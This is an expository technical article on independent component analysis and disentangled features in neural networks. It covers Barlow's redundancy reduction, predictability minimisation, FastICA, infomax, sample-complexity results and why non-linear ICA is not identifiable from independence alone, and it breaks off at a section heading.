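# Independent component analysis and disentangled features in neural networks

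## What independent and disentangled features are, and why they might help

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering separate signals from mixtures of them. In the standard example, several people talk at once in a room with several microphones. Each microphone records every voice, in different proportions, and ICA finds the combinations of recordings that isolate each voice. It needs no prior sample of any voice, but it assumes that the voices are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the value of one does not change the probability distribution of another.

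A photograph is a mixture too, since each pixel depends jointly on the object, its position and the light. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have therefore long proposed that a neural network should first separate such influences by learning internal features that are independent of one another from unlabelled data, and only then learn its task. They expect such a network to generalise better, resist disturbance better and be easier to understand.

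### Units, activations and directions

An artificial neural network is a series of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed, usually non-linear function to produce its activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training determines what their activations represent, without anyone specifying it.

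The activations of a layer with 500 hidden units can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional activation space, with one axis per unit. A direction in this space need not lie along an axis. Projecting the point onto a direction gives a weighted sum of the activations, which may track a property of the input that no single unit tracks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. Such properties are called features, though the word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively adopt one.

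In supervised learning, every training example has a label, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to that label. Unsupervised learning uses only the inputs, with an objective such as reconstructing the input from the hidden units or making the hidden units independent. An unsupervised stage is a period of unsupervised learning that sets the weights before training with labels begins.

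Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), in *Unsupervised learning*, argue for an unsupervised stage by imagining a network with 10¹⁴ parameters that runs for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years. For the network to use that capacity, a teacher would have to supply at least 10⁵ bits of correction every second, and it is hard to see where they would come from. The sensory input, however, contains enough information. Since the right response to an image nearly always depends on what caused the image, they suggest that unsupervised learning should extract the causes and a separate algorithm should learn the responses.

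### Uncorrelated, independent, sparse, disentangled

Writers on this subject use these four words for related properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Two variables are uncorrelated when their covariance, E[xy] − E[x]E[y], is zero, where E stands for the average. This rules out a straight-line trend but allows most other kinds of dependence. Independence requires the probability of every pair of values to equal the product of their separate probabilities. Let x take the values −1, 0 and 1 with probability one third each, and let y = x². Then x and xy = x³ both average 0, so the covariance is zero, yet x completely determines y. The pair x = 0, y = 1 never occurs, whereas under independence it would occur with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. A method that uses only covariances cannot distinguish x and y from two independent variables.

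A set of features is sparse when, for any one input, most of them are at or near zero. Sparse features need not be independent. If exactly one of ten units is active for each input, the code is very sparse, but the units are strongly dependent, because knowing which one is active determines the other nine. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1999) make this point about such codes in *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE*. Features can also be independent without being sparse, like ten tosses of a fair coin. In practical methods, though, the two properties often occur together. Olshausen's *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* recasts an algorithm that learns sparse codes for natural images as fitting a probability model, which makes explicit its relation to independence and to an established ICA algorithm.

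A representation is disentangled when each coordinate, or small group of coordinates, follows one factor of variation, meaning a property that varies across the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives pose, content, location and lighting as examples for natural images. Researchers often test for disentanglement on artificial scenes whose factors they know. One such dataset, Shape3D, has six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle.

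*Disentangled Representation Learning*, a 2022 survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues, reports that most models and most scores assume disentangled features are independent. But neither property implies the other. Suppose that objects are red or blue and square or round, with all four combinations equally common. One coordinate records the colour, and another records whether the object belongs to the group "red squares and blue circles". These coordinates are independent and together identify the object, but they are not disentangled, because the second changes when either colour or shape changes alone. Features can also be disentangled but dependent. Wang and colleagues describe pictures of a swinging pendulum beside a lamp, where the pendulum's angle and the lamp's position together determine the shadow. A representation with separate coordinates for the angle, the lamp's position and the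 shadow would be disentangled, but its coordinates would be dependent.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea began in physiology. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what the relays in the sensory pathways are for. He gave the most space to the hypothesis that they recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused.

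His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y, each of which either fires or does not at any moment. The relay should send no impulses for the most common input state and two for the rarest. Suppose, with figures made up for illustration, that neither input fires 90% of the time, A fires alone 5% of the time, both fire 4.5% of the time and B fires alone 0.5% of the time. In one of the two codes that satisfy this rule, Y fires whenever B does, and X fires whenever A and B differ. This code reduces the average number of impulses per moment from 0.145 to 0.105. It also makes the fibres less dependent. A and B fire together about 9.5 times as often as they would if they were independent, while X and Y fire together about 1.8 times as often. X now represents a relation between the inputs, which cannot be determined from A or B alone.

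Barlow expected such a code to help with later learning. An animal has to discover which sensory event goes with a reward, and with millions of fibres it cannot inspect every combination. A code that arranges patterns by how often they occur narrows the search. For example, a rat that runs a maze once a day should look for its cue among patterns that also occur roughly once a day. Barlow conceded that recoding would hinder some tasks, such as controlling the pupil, which depends on the average brightness that the code tends to subtract. He also apologised for not discussing the experimental evidence.

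Independence became central when Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) pointed out in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* that if the variables of a representation occur independently, the probability of any logical combination of them follows from their individual probabilities. In such a representation, called a factorial code, the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. With twenty independent yes-or-no features, twenty numbers are enough to work out how often any of the 1,048,576 possible patterns should occur. An animal can then notice that some combination precedes food more often than chance would predict, without having already counted how often that combination occurs. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, went further and called knowledge of what usually happens a prerequisite of ordinary learning.

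Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, later judged that he had been wrong to stress compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, whereas the first visual area of the cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so the capacity for representing an image seems to grow from eye to cortex. He now thought the purpose of coding was to make statistical structure explicit. A factorial code would still do that, but he expected one to be extremely hard to achieve with the number of elements found in sensory systems.

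Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way to train neural networks to produce independent features. Each code unit is paired with a small network that learns to predict its activation from those of all the other units. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the squared prediction error and adjusts the code unit to increase it. If any combination of the other units carries information about a unit, a good enough predictor will use it, and training then changes the unit's weights to make the unit less predictable. Because the predictors can be non-linear, the procedure can detect dependence like that between x and x², which methods based on correlation miss. Schmidhuber conjectured that the objective reaches its maximum at a factorial code of on-off units wherever one exists, but proved this only for special cases.

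His experiments were tiny, and he called them toy experiments. In one, four patterns occurred with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. These patterns have a factorial code with two units, each active a third of the time, since 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 and 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The method found such a code in seven of ten runs. With sixteen equally likely patterns, the success rate was nine in ten when the patterns were presented as four-digit binary strings and the weights changed after every pattern. It was one in ten when each pattern had its own input line and the weights changed only after a full pass through the set. He did not train a classifier on the code in any of these experiments.

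### Three claims, and the reasoning behind each

Of the proposed benefits, better generalisation has the most developed argument. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) assume that several factors produce the data, and that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly holds across many settings of the others. If one coordinate follows only shape, a classifier that has learned shapes from red objects should also recognise them in blue ones. This would matter most for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, meaning performance on data that differ systematically from the training data. The argument depends on disentanglement, though, and hardly on independence. Bengio and colleagues also recommend assuming that good high-level factors depend on each other in simple, typically linear ways. Hinton and Sejnowski likewise see no need for independent features in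 the lower layers of a network, because features such as noses and mouths are highly correlated in images and become approximately independent only once one knows that a face is present.

Some evidence suggests that disentangled inputs can help a neural network. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes an artificial task, from work by Gulcehre and Bengio, on which ordinary deep supervised networks failed. The task became feasible when the input was completely disentangled. The experiment does not show whether an independence objective can produce such an input from raw data.

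Schmidhuber also expected independent features to speed up supervised learning. When the inputs to a linear network are uncorrelated, the matrix of second derivatives of its error (the Hessian) is diagonal, so the best value of one weight does not depend on the others and simple training methods converge quickly. He noted that this argument requires only uncorrelated inputs, a weaker condition than independence, and added that non-linear networks "ought to profit as well".

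Disentangled features could make a network more robust or less robust. A disturbance such as a change in lighting should move only the coordinates for lighting, so a classifier that gives those coordinates no weight should not be affected. Barlow argues similarly, in terms of signal and noise, that once a component has its own channel, it no longer interferes with the detection of everything else. But redundancy makes it possible to correct errors. If three units carry the same fact, the network can lose one and still have the answer, and a strictly factorial code has no such spare units. The theory alone does not determine which effect is larger, and this may well depend on whether the disturbance affects the scene or the units themselves.

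To interpret a unit, people usually look at the inputs that activate it. This works well for a monosemantic feature, which responds to a single recognisable thing, and badly for a polysemantic one, which responds to several unrelated things. If units are independent, we may also be able to describe each one without constantly referring to the others. But independence does not guarantee that the description will be familiar. Barlow predicted that the outputs of his recoding might correspond to rather complex features of the input, and the fibre that fires when A and B differ is a mild example.

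Elhage and colleagues trace many polysemantic units to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. The overlap makes features interfere with one another, but when each feature is rarely active, this interference can do less harm than leaving features out. A common tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Its training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and few active entries, but not independence.

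### What would count as evidence

Testing any of these claims requires a control network, because each is about the difference an independence objective makes. The experimenter trains two networks with the same architecture on the same data, tunes settings such as the learning rate with equal care, and gives only one network the independence objective. Generalisation, robustness and interpretability need separate tests, because an improvement in one does not imply an improvement in the others. The generalisation test compares accuracy on new data, both similar to the training data and systematically different from it. The robustness test compares accuracy under noise or deliberate tampering. The interpretability test compares how well people can identify what the units respond to, or uses an agreed score to measure this.

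The control also has to separate the effect of independence from the effects of other changes made with it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained a network to rebuild its input using mappings as simple as possible, fed the resulting codes to a speech classifier that was prone to overfitting, and obtained excellent performance on new data. Their codes were usually sparse and only sometimes factorial, and the method did not enforce either property, so the result is not evidence that independence in particular helps. If the independence objective is used in an unsupervised stage, the control should also have an unsupervised stage with a different objective, because exposure to unlabelled data may help by itself. A third network with features that are only uncorrelated would show whether full independence adds anything. The experimenter should also measure whether the features became more independent.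 The comparison should be repeated from many random starting weights, because Schmidhuber's procedure missed the factorial code in three runs out of ten, even on four patterns.

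## How linear independent component analysis works

ICA in its standard form starts from a model of how the data arose. Write the recordings of n microphones at one moment as a vector x, and the n voices as a vector s. Each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, so

x = As,

where the mixing matrix A contains the weights. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, a widely used tutorial, leave out noise and time delays and assume as many microphones as voices. Anyone who knew A could invert it and compute the voices as s = Wx, with W = A⁻¹. The difficulty is that the analyst has only x, and must estimate A and s together.

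No method can recover the original scale, sign or order of the sources in s. Doubling a voice and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or reordering the voices along with their columns. By convention, each source has mean zero and variance one, which fixes the scale but not the sign or order.

With mixing weights from the tutorial, the recordings are x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. If each source is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the recordings have four equally likely values, (5, 3), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−5, −3), which are the corners of a parallelogram. The second source is (x₁ − x₂)/2, and ICA has to find that combination from the four points alone.

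### Centring and whitening

The analyst first centres the data by subtracting the mean of each recording, then whitens them with a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. In the example, the recordings have variances 13 and 5 and covariance 7, so they are far from white. The usual method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, then rescales the data to variance one along each direction. If the covariance matrix is EDEᵀ, with the directions in E and the variances in D, the whitened data are ED^(−1/2)Eᵀx. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a square rotated by an unknown angle.

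The whitened data are a rotation of the sources, possibly with a reflection, because both are uncorrelated with variance one and no other linear transformation preserves that. Whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, or from 10,000 to 4,950 for a hundred sources, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja say that it solves half the problem.

Covariances cannot solve the other half of the problem, finding the right rotation, because every rotation of whitened data is also white. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, describes ICA as an extension of PCA, which imposes independence only up to the second order and therefore returns perpendicular directions. PCA could not have returned the columns of A in the example, (2, 2) and (3, 1), because they are not perpendicular.

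### Why the search is for non-Gaussian directions

ICA chooses the angle using the central limit theorem, under which sums of independent variables tend towards the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Any projection of the whitened data is a weighted sum of the sources, so if two or more sources have substantial weight, the projection will usually be closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. A projection is least Gaussian when all the weight is on one source. The analyst can therefore look for the least Gaussian projections and expect each one to be a source.

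An exact argument supports this heuristic one. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. Total correlation measures how far a joint distribution is from the product of its marginals, and it equals the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Rotating the data does not change the joint entropy, so rotation can reduce the total correlation only by reducing the sum of the separate entropies. Among variables with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Minimising dependence among whitened coordinates is therefore the same as maximising their total departure from Gaussianity, if we measure that departure by entropy.

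Entropy is hard to estimate from samples, so the classical substitute is excess kurtosis, which is E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable y with mean zero and variance one. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with heavy tails and negative for flat ones. If it is not normalized by the variance, the excess kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their excess kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a constant c multiplies its excess kurtosis by c⁴.

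### The two-source example, angle by angle

A source that is always ±1 has E[s⁴] = 1, so its excess kurtosis is −2. In the whitened square, a projection at angle θ from the first source is y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ, and the two properties give its excess kurtosis as

−2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis of the projection y, E[y⁴] − 3, is −2 at 0 and 90 degrees, where y is a single source. It is −1.25 at 30 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees. The 45-degree value is easy to check by hand, since y is 0 half the time and ±√2 the other half, so E[y⁴] = 2. We can find the sources by choosing the angles where the excess kurtosis is furthest from zero.

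The coordinates at 45 degrees, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. Exactly one of them is zero at any moment, so if the first is zero, the second is not. They are also sparser than the true sources, which are never zero, so an algorithm that selected for sparseness would choose these coordinates instead of the sources.

If the sources are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle. No other measure would help, because the joint density of two whitened Gaussian variables depends only on x₁² + x₂². The cloud of points is circular, and every pair of perpendicular axes gives independent coordinates.

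### What the linear model identifies

Comon (1994) showed that if x = As, the sources are independent, A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, then the data determine the sources up to order and scale (including sign).

The proof depends on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Pavan and Miranda (2018) point out in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* that much of ICA's theory is based on this theorem. It states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. With two sources, any rotation that is not a multiple of 90 degrees puts both sources into both outputs, so the outputs can be independent only if both sources are Gaussian. One non-Gaussian source is enough to rule out every wrong angle, which is why the condition allows a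 single Gaussian source.

The guarantee holds only if the model is true, but the algorithm returns directions either way. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when the model is false, maximising non-Gaussianity still gives the most non-Gaussian projections, which statisticians were already looking for in projection pursuit. These projections may be interesting, but they need not be independent. The guarantee also fails in general when the mixing is non-linear.

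### FastICA

Hyvärinen and Oja's own algorithm, FastICA, finds one direction at a time in the whitened data. It starts from a random vector w of length one and repeats two operations until w stops changing direction:

w⁺ = E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w, then w = w⁺/‖w⁺‖.

Here g is the derivative of the function G that measures non-Gaussianity, g′ is the derivative of g, and the averages are over the data. For kurtosis, g(y) can be y³, and the update becomes w⁺ = E[x(wᵀx)³] − 3w.

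Convergence is fast in the square example. If w is at angle θ from the first source, the update gives w⁺ = −2(cos³θ, sin³θ) along the two source axes. The minus sign doesn't matter because w and −w define the same direction, so each step replaces tan θ with its cube. Starting from 30 degrees, the angle falls to 10.9 degrees, then 0.4, then about 0.00002. A start at exactly 45 degrees would stay there, but any deviation grows at every step. These figures assume exact averages, and real samples add error.

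To find further sources, the analyst runs the same update with another vector and, after every step, subtracts its projections onto the directions already found. Errors in the early directions therefore carry over to the later ones. Alternatively, the analyst can update all the vectors together and make them perpendicular after each step, treating them all equally.

A few extreme values can dominate an estimate of kurtosis. In a sample of 1,000, a single value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10 to the estimate of E[y⁴], which is 3 for a Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly than y⁴, such as G(y) = log cosh y, whose derivative is tanh y, or G(y) = −exp(−y²/2).

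### Infomax, a one-layer network that performs ICA

In *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution*, Bell and Sejnowski (1995) approached ICA through a one-layer neural network that passes the weighted sums yᵢ = wᵢᵀx through an S-shaped function. Training maximises the information that the outputs carry about the inputs, so the method is called infomax. Without noise, this is equivalent to maximising the joint entropy of the outputs.

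The joint entropy equals the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their total correlation, so training can raise it by spreading each unit's output more evenly over its range or by making the units less dependent. These goals are compatible when the S-shaped function matches the cumulative distribution of a source. A unit that isolates that source then has a perfectly even output, and independent units have zero total correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja report proofs that, with this choice of function, infomax is equivalent to fitting the ICA model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the W that makes the observed data most probable.

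One common form of the learning rule is

W ← W + μ[I + φ(y)yᵀ]W,

where μ is a small step size, I is the identity matrix and, for the logistic function σ, φ(y) = 1 − 2σ(y). Changes to W stop, on average, when the matrix in brackets averages to zero. Away from its diagonal, this requires E[φ(yᵢ)yⱼ] = 0 for every pair of different units. Since φ is non-linear, the rule, like Schmidhuber's non-linear predictors, also responds to dependence that leaves the covariance at zero.

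The S-shaped function in Bell and Sejnowski's network is especially suited to sources with higher kurtosis than a Gaussian, according to *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources* (1997), which develops a related algorithm for mixtures of sources with higher and lower kurtosis. The ±1 sources have negative excess kurtosis, so the original rule would not converge to them. FastICA can handle either kind without requiring the user to specify in advance which is present.

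An infomax layer has the same form as the first hidden layer of an ordinary network, so its W can be trained without labels and then used as that layer's starting weights.

### Brain recordings and natural images

Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately created several of the sources, which are usually unknown in real data. The researchers recorded the magnetic field around a volunteer's head through 122 channels while the volunteer blinked, moved their eyes sideways and bit down for up to 20 seconds. They also put a digital watch a metre away. FastICA produced separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the watch, and two for the biting, apparently from two sets of muscles. The watch appeared only after the researchers filtered out slow signals. The linear model fits this case well because magnetic fields from separate sources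 add up at each sensor.

ICA can also be applied to natural images. The analyst cuts small patches at random from photographs and lists the pixel values of each patch as a vector, so a 16 × 16 patch becomes a point in 256 dimensions. Under the ICA model, each patch is a weighted sum of fixed basis images (the columns of A), and the weights are the independent sources. Each row of W is a filter that computes one of the weights from the pixels.

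Olshausen and Field (1996) learned a sparse code from patches of natural images, and Bell and Sejnowski (1997) applied ICA to such patches. Both methods produced filters that each respond to edges at a particular place and orientation, much like simple cells in the visual cortex. PCA instead gives filters with waves that extend across the whole patch.

Edges are rare at any one place and angle, so the output of an edge filter is near zero for most patches and large for a few. The output is therefore sparse and has high kurtosis. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) models such sources simply, as zero most of the time and Gaussian otherwise. If such a source is active one time in ten, its excess kurtosis is 3/0.1 − 3 = 27. For images, then, seeking sparseness and seeking non-Gaussianity lead to similar filters, unlike in the example of the square. The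 filters do not prove that photographs are sums of independent edges, because ICA would return the most non-Gaussian directions even if they were not.

### Similar filters in networks trained with labels

Convolutional neural networks, long the standard design for image recognition, also begin with filters, which they apply to every part of the image. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) compared these filters with those of ICA. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They also took 100,000 unlabelled patches of 64 × 64 pixels from the same collection, reduced them to 600 dimensions with PCA, and ran ICA on the result. Both AlexNet's first layer and ICA produced localised, striped edge filters.

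For AlexNet and two later networks, they also saved the weights at 50 points during training, applied the first-layer filters to random patches, rescaled each filter's output to variance one and averaged the excess kurtosis over filters. This average was near zero at the start and rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps in all three networks. In AlexNet, whose filters they displayed, the edge filters formed during the same period and then became sharper.

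The timing is good evidence that supervised training finds non-Gaussian directions early. It is weaker evidence that the networks do ICA, because Ricci and colleagues measured the kurtosis of each filter's output but not the dependence between filters. Two copies of one edge filter would both have high-kurtosis outputs, even though those outputs would be completely dependent. The visual resemblance between the filters also doesn't show how closely the two sets agree.

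### How much data the search needs

FastICA converges in a few steps once it is near a source, but in high dimensions most of the difficulty lies in getting near one. An equal mixture of 100 independent ±1 sources has an excess kurtosis of only −2/100, so a typical direction looks almost Gaussian. (*ICA Lens* (2026), which applies ICA to language models, finds the same for random projections of their activations.)

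Ricci and colleagues studied this search with synthetic data in d dimensions. The data are Gaussian in every direction except one, where the researchers add a ±1 variable to the Gaussian noise. They then whiten the data so that PCA cannot detect that direction. The overlap between a random starting vector and the hidden direction, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is about 1/√d. The non-Gaussian signal depends on the fourth power of the overlap, so it starts at about 1/d², and the algorithm needs many samples to distinguish it from chance fluctuations.

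The table gives the number of samples needed to find the direction, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a power of d.

| Method | Samples needed | With d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, with unlimited computing | d | 50 |
| Best possible efficient algorithm | d² | 2,500 |
| Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed objective | d² | 2,500 |
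| Plain stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 125,000 |
| FastICA, one step from a random start | d⁴ | 6,250,000 |

The FastICA theorem covers a single step on one large batch. With about d⁴ samples, that step finds the direction almost perfectly, but with fewer than about d³ it does no better than the random start. Four-step simulations with d = 50 were consistent with the theorem. The overlap stayed at chance level with d² samples per batch, and the algorithm found the direction within a few steps with d⁴.

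Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch, does better here than the specialised algorithm. This is interesting because it is the usual way to train neural networks. Smoothing, which averages the objective over many directions around the current one, reduces the number of examples needed to d², but only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data. In this model, excess kurtosis is suitable, but the two functions that Hyvärinen and Oja prefer for their resistance to outliers are not.

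In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) established the limits of d and d² and devised a starting point from which FastICA needs only about d² samples. So the weakness is more in the random start than in the update. *Federated Independent Component Analysis via Spectral Alignment and Robust Aggregation* (2025) cites proofs that FastICA, run one component at a time, can attain the best possible error rate.

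The d² limit does not apply to every ICA problem. *Max vs Min* (Vempala and Xiao, 2014) presents an efficient algorithm for the standard ICA model, and the amount of data it needs grows almost linearly with d. That model allows at most one Gaussian source, whereas the synthetic data of Ricci and colleagues have only one non-Gaussian direction. For algorithms that search for several directions at once, *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (2026) predicts that the number of components they can recover falls in steps as the learning rate rises.

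Photographs were easier for FastICA than the synthetic data. On ImageNet patches, Ricci and colleagues found that it made no progress with 2d samples but improved from the start with 2d², far fewer than d⁴. They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of images, though they did not identify the mechanism. Skewness cannot explain it, because the usual measures of non-Gaussianity are symmetric, so FastICA cannot use skewness. When they gave the hidden variable a skewed distribution with zero excess kurtosis (values −1, 0 and 2 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6), FastICA found nothing.

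Part of the answer may be that people usually reduce the data with PCA first. *Reduce and Conquer*, a workshop paper by Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, proves for another synthetic model that FastICA then needs a number of samples only proportional to the original dimension. The paper also reports that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet find the leading principal components of the patches before, or at the same time as, non-Gaussian directions. Ordinary training may therefore perform the same reduction without being programmed to.

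These results weaken one argument for learning independent features before using labels. The networks of Ricci and colleagues learned edge filters from supervised training alone, with no independence objective. When labelled images are plentiful, the first layer can therefore learn such filters without a separate ICA stage. An ICA stage could still reduce the number of labels or the training time needed, which these experiments did not test. It could also matter more in deeper layers, whose features would have to vary with properties such as an object's shape or pose. Pixels depend on those properties non-linearly, so Comon's guarantee does not cover them.

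## Why independence alone cannot identify non-linear features

Suppose the data are x = f(s), where s contains n independent sources and f is an unknown function that is smooth and invertible but not necessarily linear. This model describes a photograph better than the linear model does. The obvious extension of ICA is to train a flexible network until its outputs are independent and hope that they are the sources.

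Independence alone generally cannot identify the sources when the mixing is non-linear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in much more than order and scale. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem rules this out for linear ICA, but it covers only weighted sums, and non-linear functions of the same sources can be independent.

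### The Darmois construction

The argument rests on a recipe that Darmois published in 1952, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). Take any two continuous variables x₁ and x₂, however strongly they depend on each other. Write F for the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value no larger than the one observed, and define

y₁ = F(x₁), y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁).

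The first output is the rank of x₁ among all its possible values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. Growth charts for children use the same method. They convert height, which depends strongly on age, into a percentile among children of the same age, which does not depend on age.

The outputs are independent because ranks are always evenly spread. Whatever the value of x₁, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so knowing x₁ (and therefore y₁) gives no information about y₂. With more variables, we rank each one given all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), which restates Hyvärinen and Pajunen's proof, compares this to the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time.

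The recipe does not use the sources. We can also first replace x₁ with any function h(x₁, x₂) and then construct a second variable that is independent of it, so any such function could pass as an independent component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable would qualify, which for a photograph would mean any single pixel. Requiring non-Gaussian outputs does not help either, because applying a suitable increasing function to an output can give it any continuous distribution without affecting independence.

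### Independent outputs that mix both sources

For example, two flickering lamps have independent brightnesses s₁ and s₂, each following an exponential distribution with mean 1. One sensor records their total brightness and the other records only the second lamp, so x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂.

The joint density of the brightnesses is e^−(s₁+s₂), which depends only on their total. Among moments with the same total, s₂ is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that total, and the construction gives

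y₁ = 1 − (1 + s₁ + s₂)e^−(s₁+s₂), y₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

The first output is the percentile rank of the total light, written as a fraction, and the second is the second lamp's share of that total. The outputs are exactly independent, but both change when either lamp changes. For example, if s₂ stays at 3 while s₁ rises from 1 to 3, the outputs go from (0.91, 0.75) to (0.98, 0.50).

Processing the sensors in the opposite order gives the outputs 1 − e^(−s₂) and 1 − e^(−s₁), each of which depends on only one lamp. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that reordering the variables generally gives a different solution. Here both orders give perfectly independent outputs and let us reconstruct the sensor readings exactly, so a score based only on independence and reconstruction cannot distinguish the order that recovered the lamps from the one that didn't.

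The mixing in this example is linear, and linear ICA would have found the lamps. The ambiguity comes from allowing the unmixing function to be non-linear. Total and share are also sensible features, and someone choosing a camera exposure might prefer them.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second family of false solutions, which use transformations that preserve the distribution of the sources. For instance, we can turn each of two true sources into a standard Gaussian variable with an increasing function, rotate the pair by any angle, and then apply the inverse functions. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but at most angles each mixes both sources. More data cannot help, since every angle fits the data perfectly.

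Even if Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation, or any later independence objective, made a deep network's units perfectly independent, those units might not correspond to the factors of variation. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement in 2019. A network may still tend towards the right solution, but because of its architecture or training method rather than the independence objective.

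One remedy is to restrict the mixing function. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles locally. But it is hard to know whether the process that turns a scene into pixels meets such a condition. Most of the results below instead rely on additional information about the sources.

### Sources that change over time

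Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used the fact that the statistics of many signals change over time. Their method cuts a recording into segments, labels every data point with the number of its segment, and trains an ordinary network to predict that number. Linear ICA then separates the features in the network's last hidden layer.

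In the lamp example, suppose the first lamp is twice as bright on average during a second segment. The lamps are still independent in that segment, but the total and the share are not, because a large total now usually comes from the first lamp. The second lamp's average share is about 0.46 when the total is 1 and 0.23 when the total is 8. Requiring independence within every segment therefore rules out the total and the share as a false solution.

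To tell the two segments apart, the classifier needs the logarithm of the ratio of their probability densities, which is s₁/2 − log 2. The mixing function stretches both densities equally, so its effect cancels and the ratio depends only on the first lamp. If there were a third segment in which only the second lamp was brighter, the network would have to represent s₂ as well. But if the two lamps always brightened together, the classifier would need only their total brightness, and training could not separate the two lamps.

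The general theorem has the same form. The log-density of source i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) plus a constant for that segment, where q is a fixed function such as the negative square or negative absolute value. The log-ratio between segment τ and segment 1 is then

Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + constant.

Since the network computes its answer as a linear function of the last hidden layer, that layer must equal the vector of q(sᵢ) up to an invertible linear map. This result requires a smooth invertible mixing function, as many hidden features as sources, and coefficients λ whose differences span all n dimensions. It also assumes unlimited data and a classifier that reaches the optimum. Linear ICA then recovers each q(sᵢ), which may be only a source's absolute value.

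Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 simulated sources mixed by neural networks of different depths. When the mixing had more than one layer, their method recovered the sources reasonably well, while a linear ICA method, a kernel method and an autoencoder all failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more mixing layers.

Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained the network on magnetic recordings from the brains of nine resting volunteers. In separate sessions, a linear classifier used the features to predict whether a volunteer was receiving sound, images, touch or no stimulus. The classifier was consistently more accurate with these features than with those from the other methods, and networks with three or more layers did better than a single layer. However, they note that whitening could replace the final ICA step without changing these accuracies. The experiment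 therefore supports learning from the segments, but gives no evidence that the ICA step improved the features. It also could not test whether the method recovered the true sources, because those are unknown.

### Other observed variables, and pairs of views

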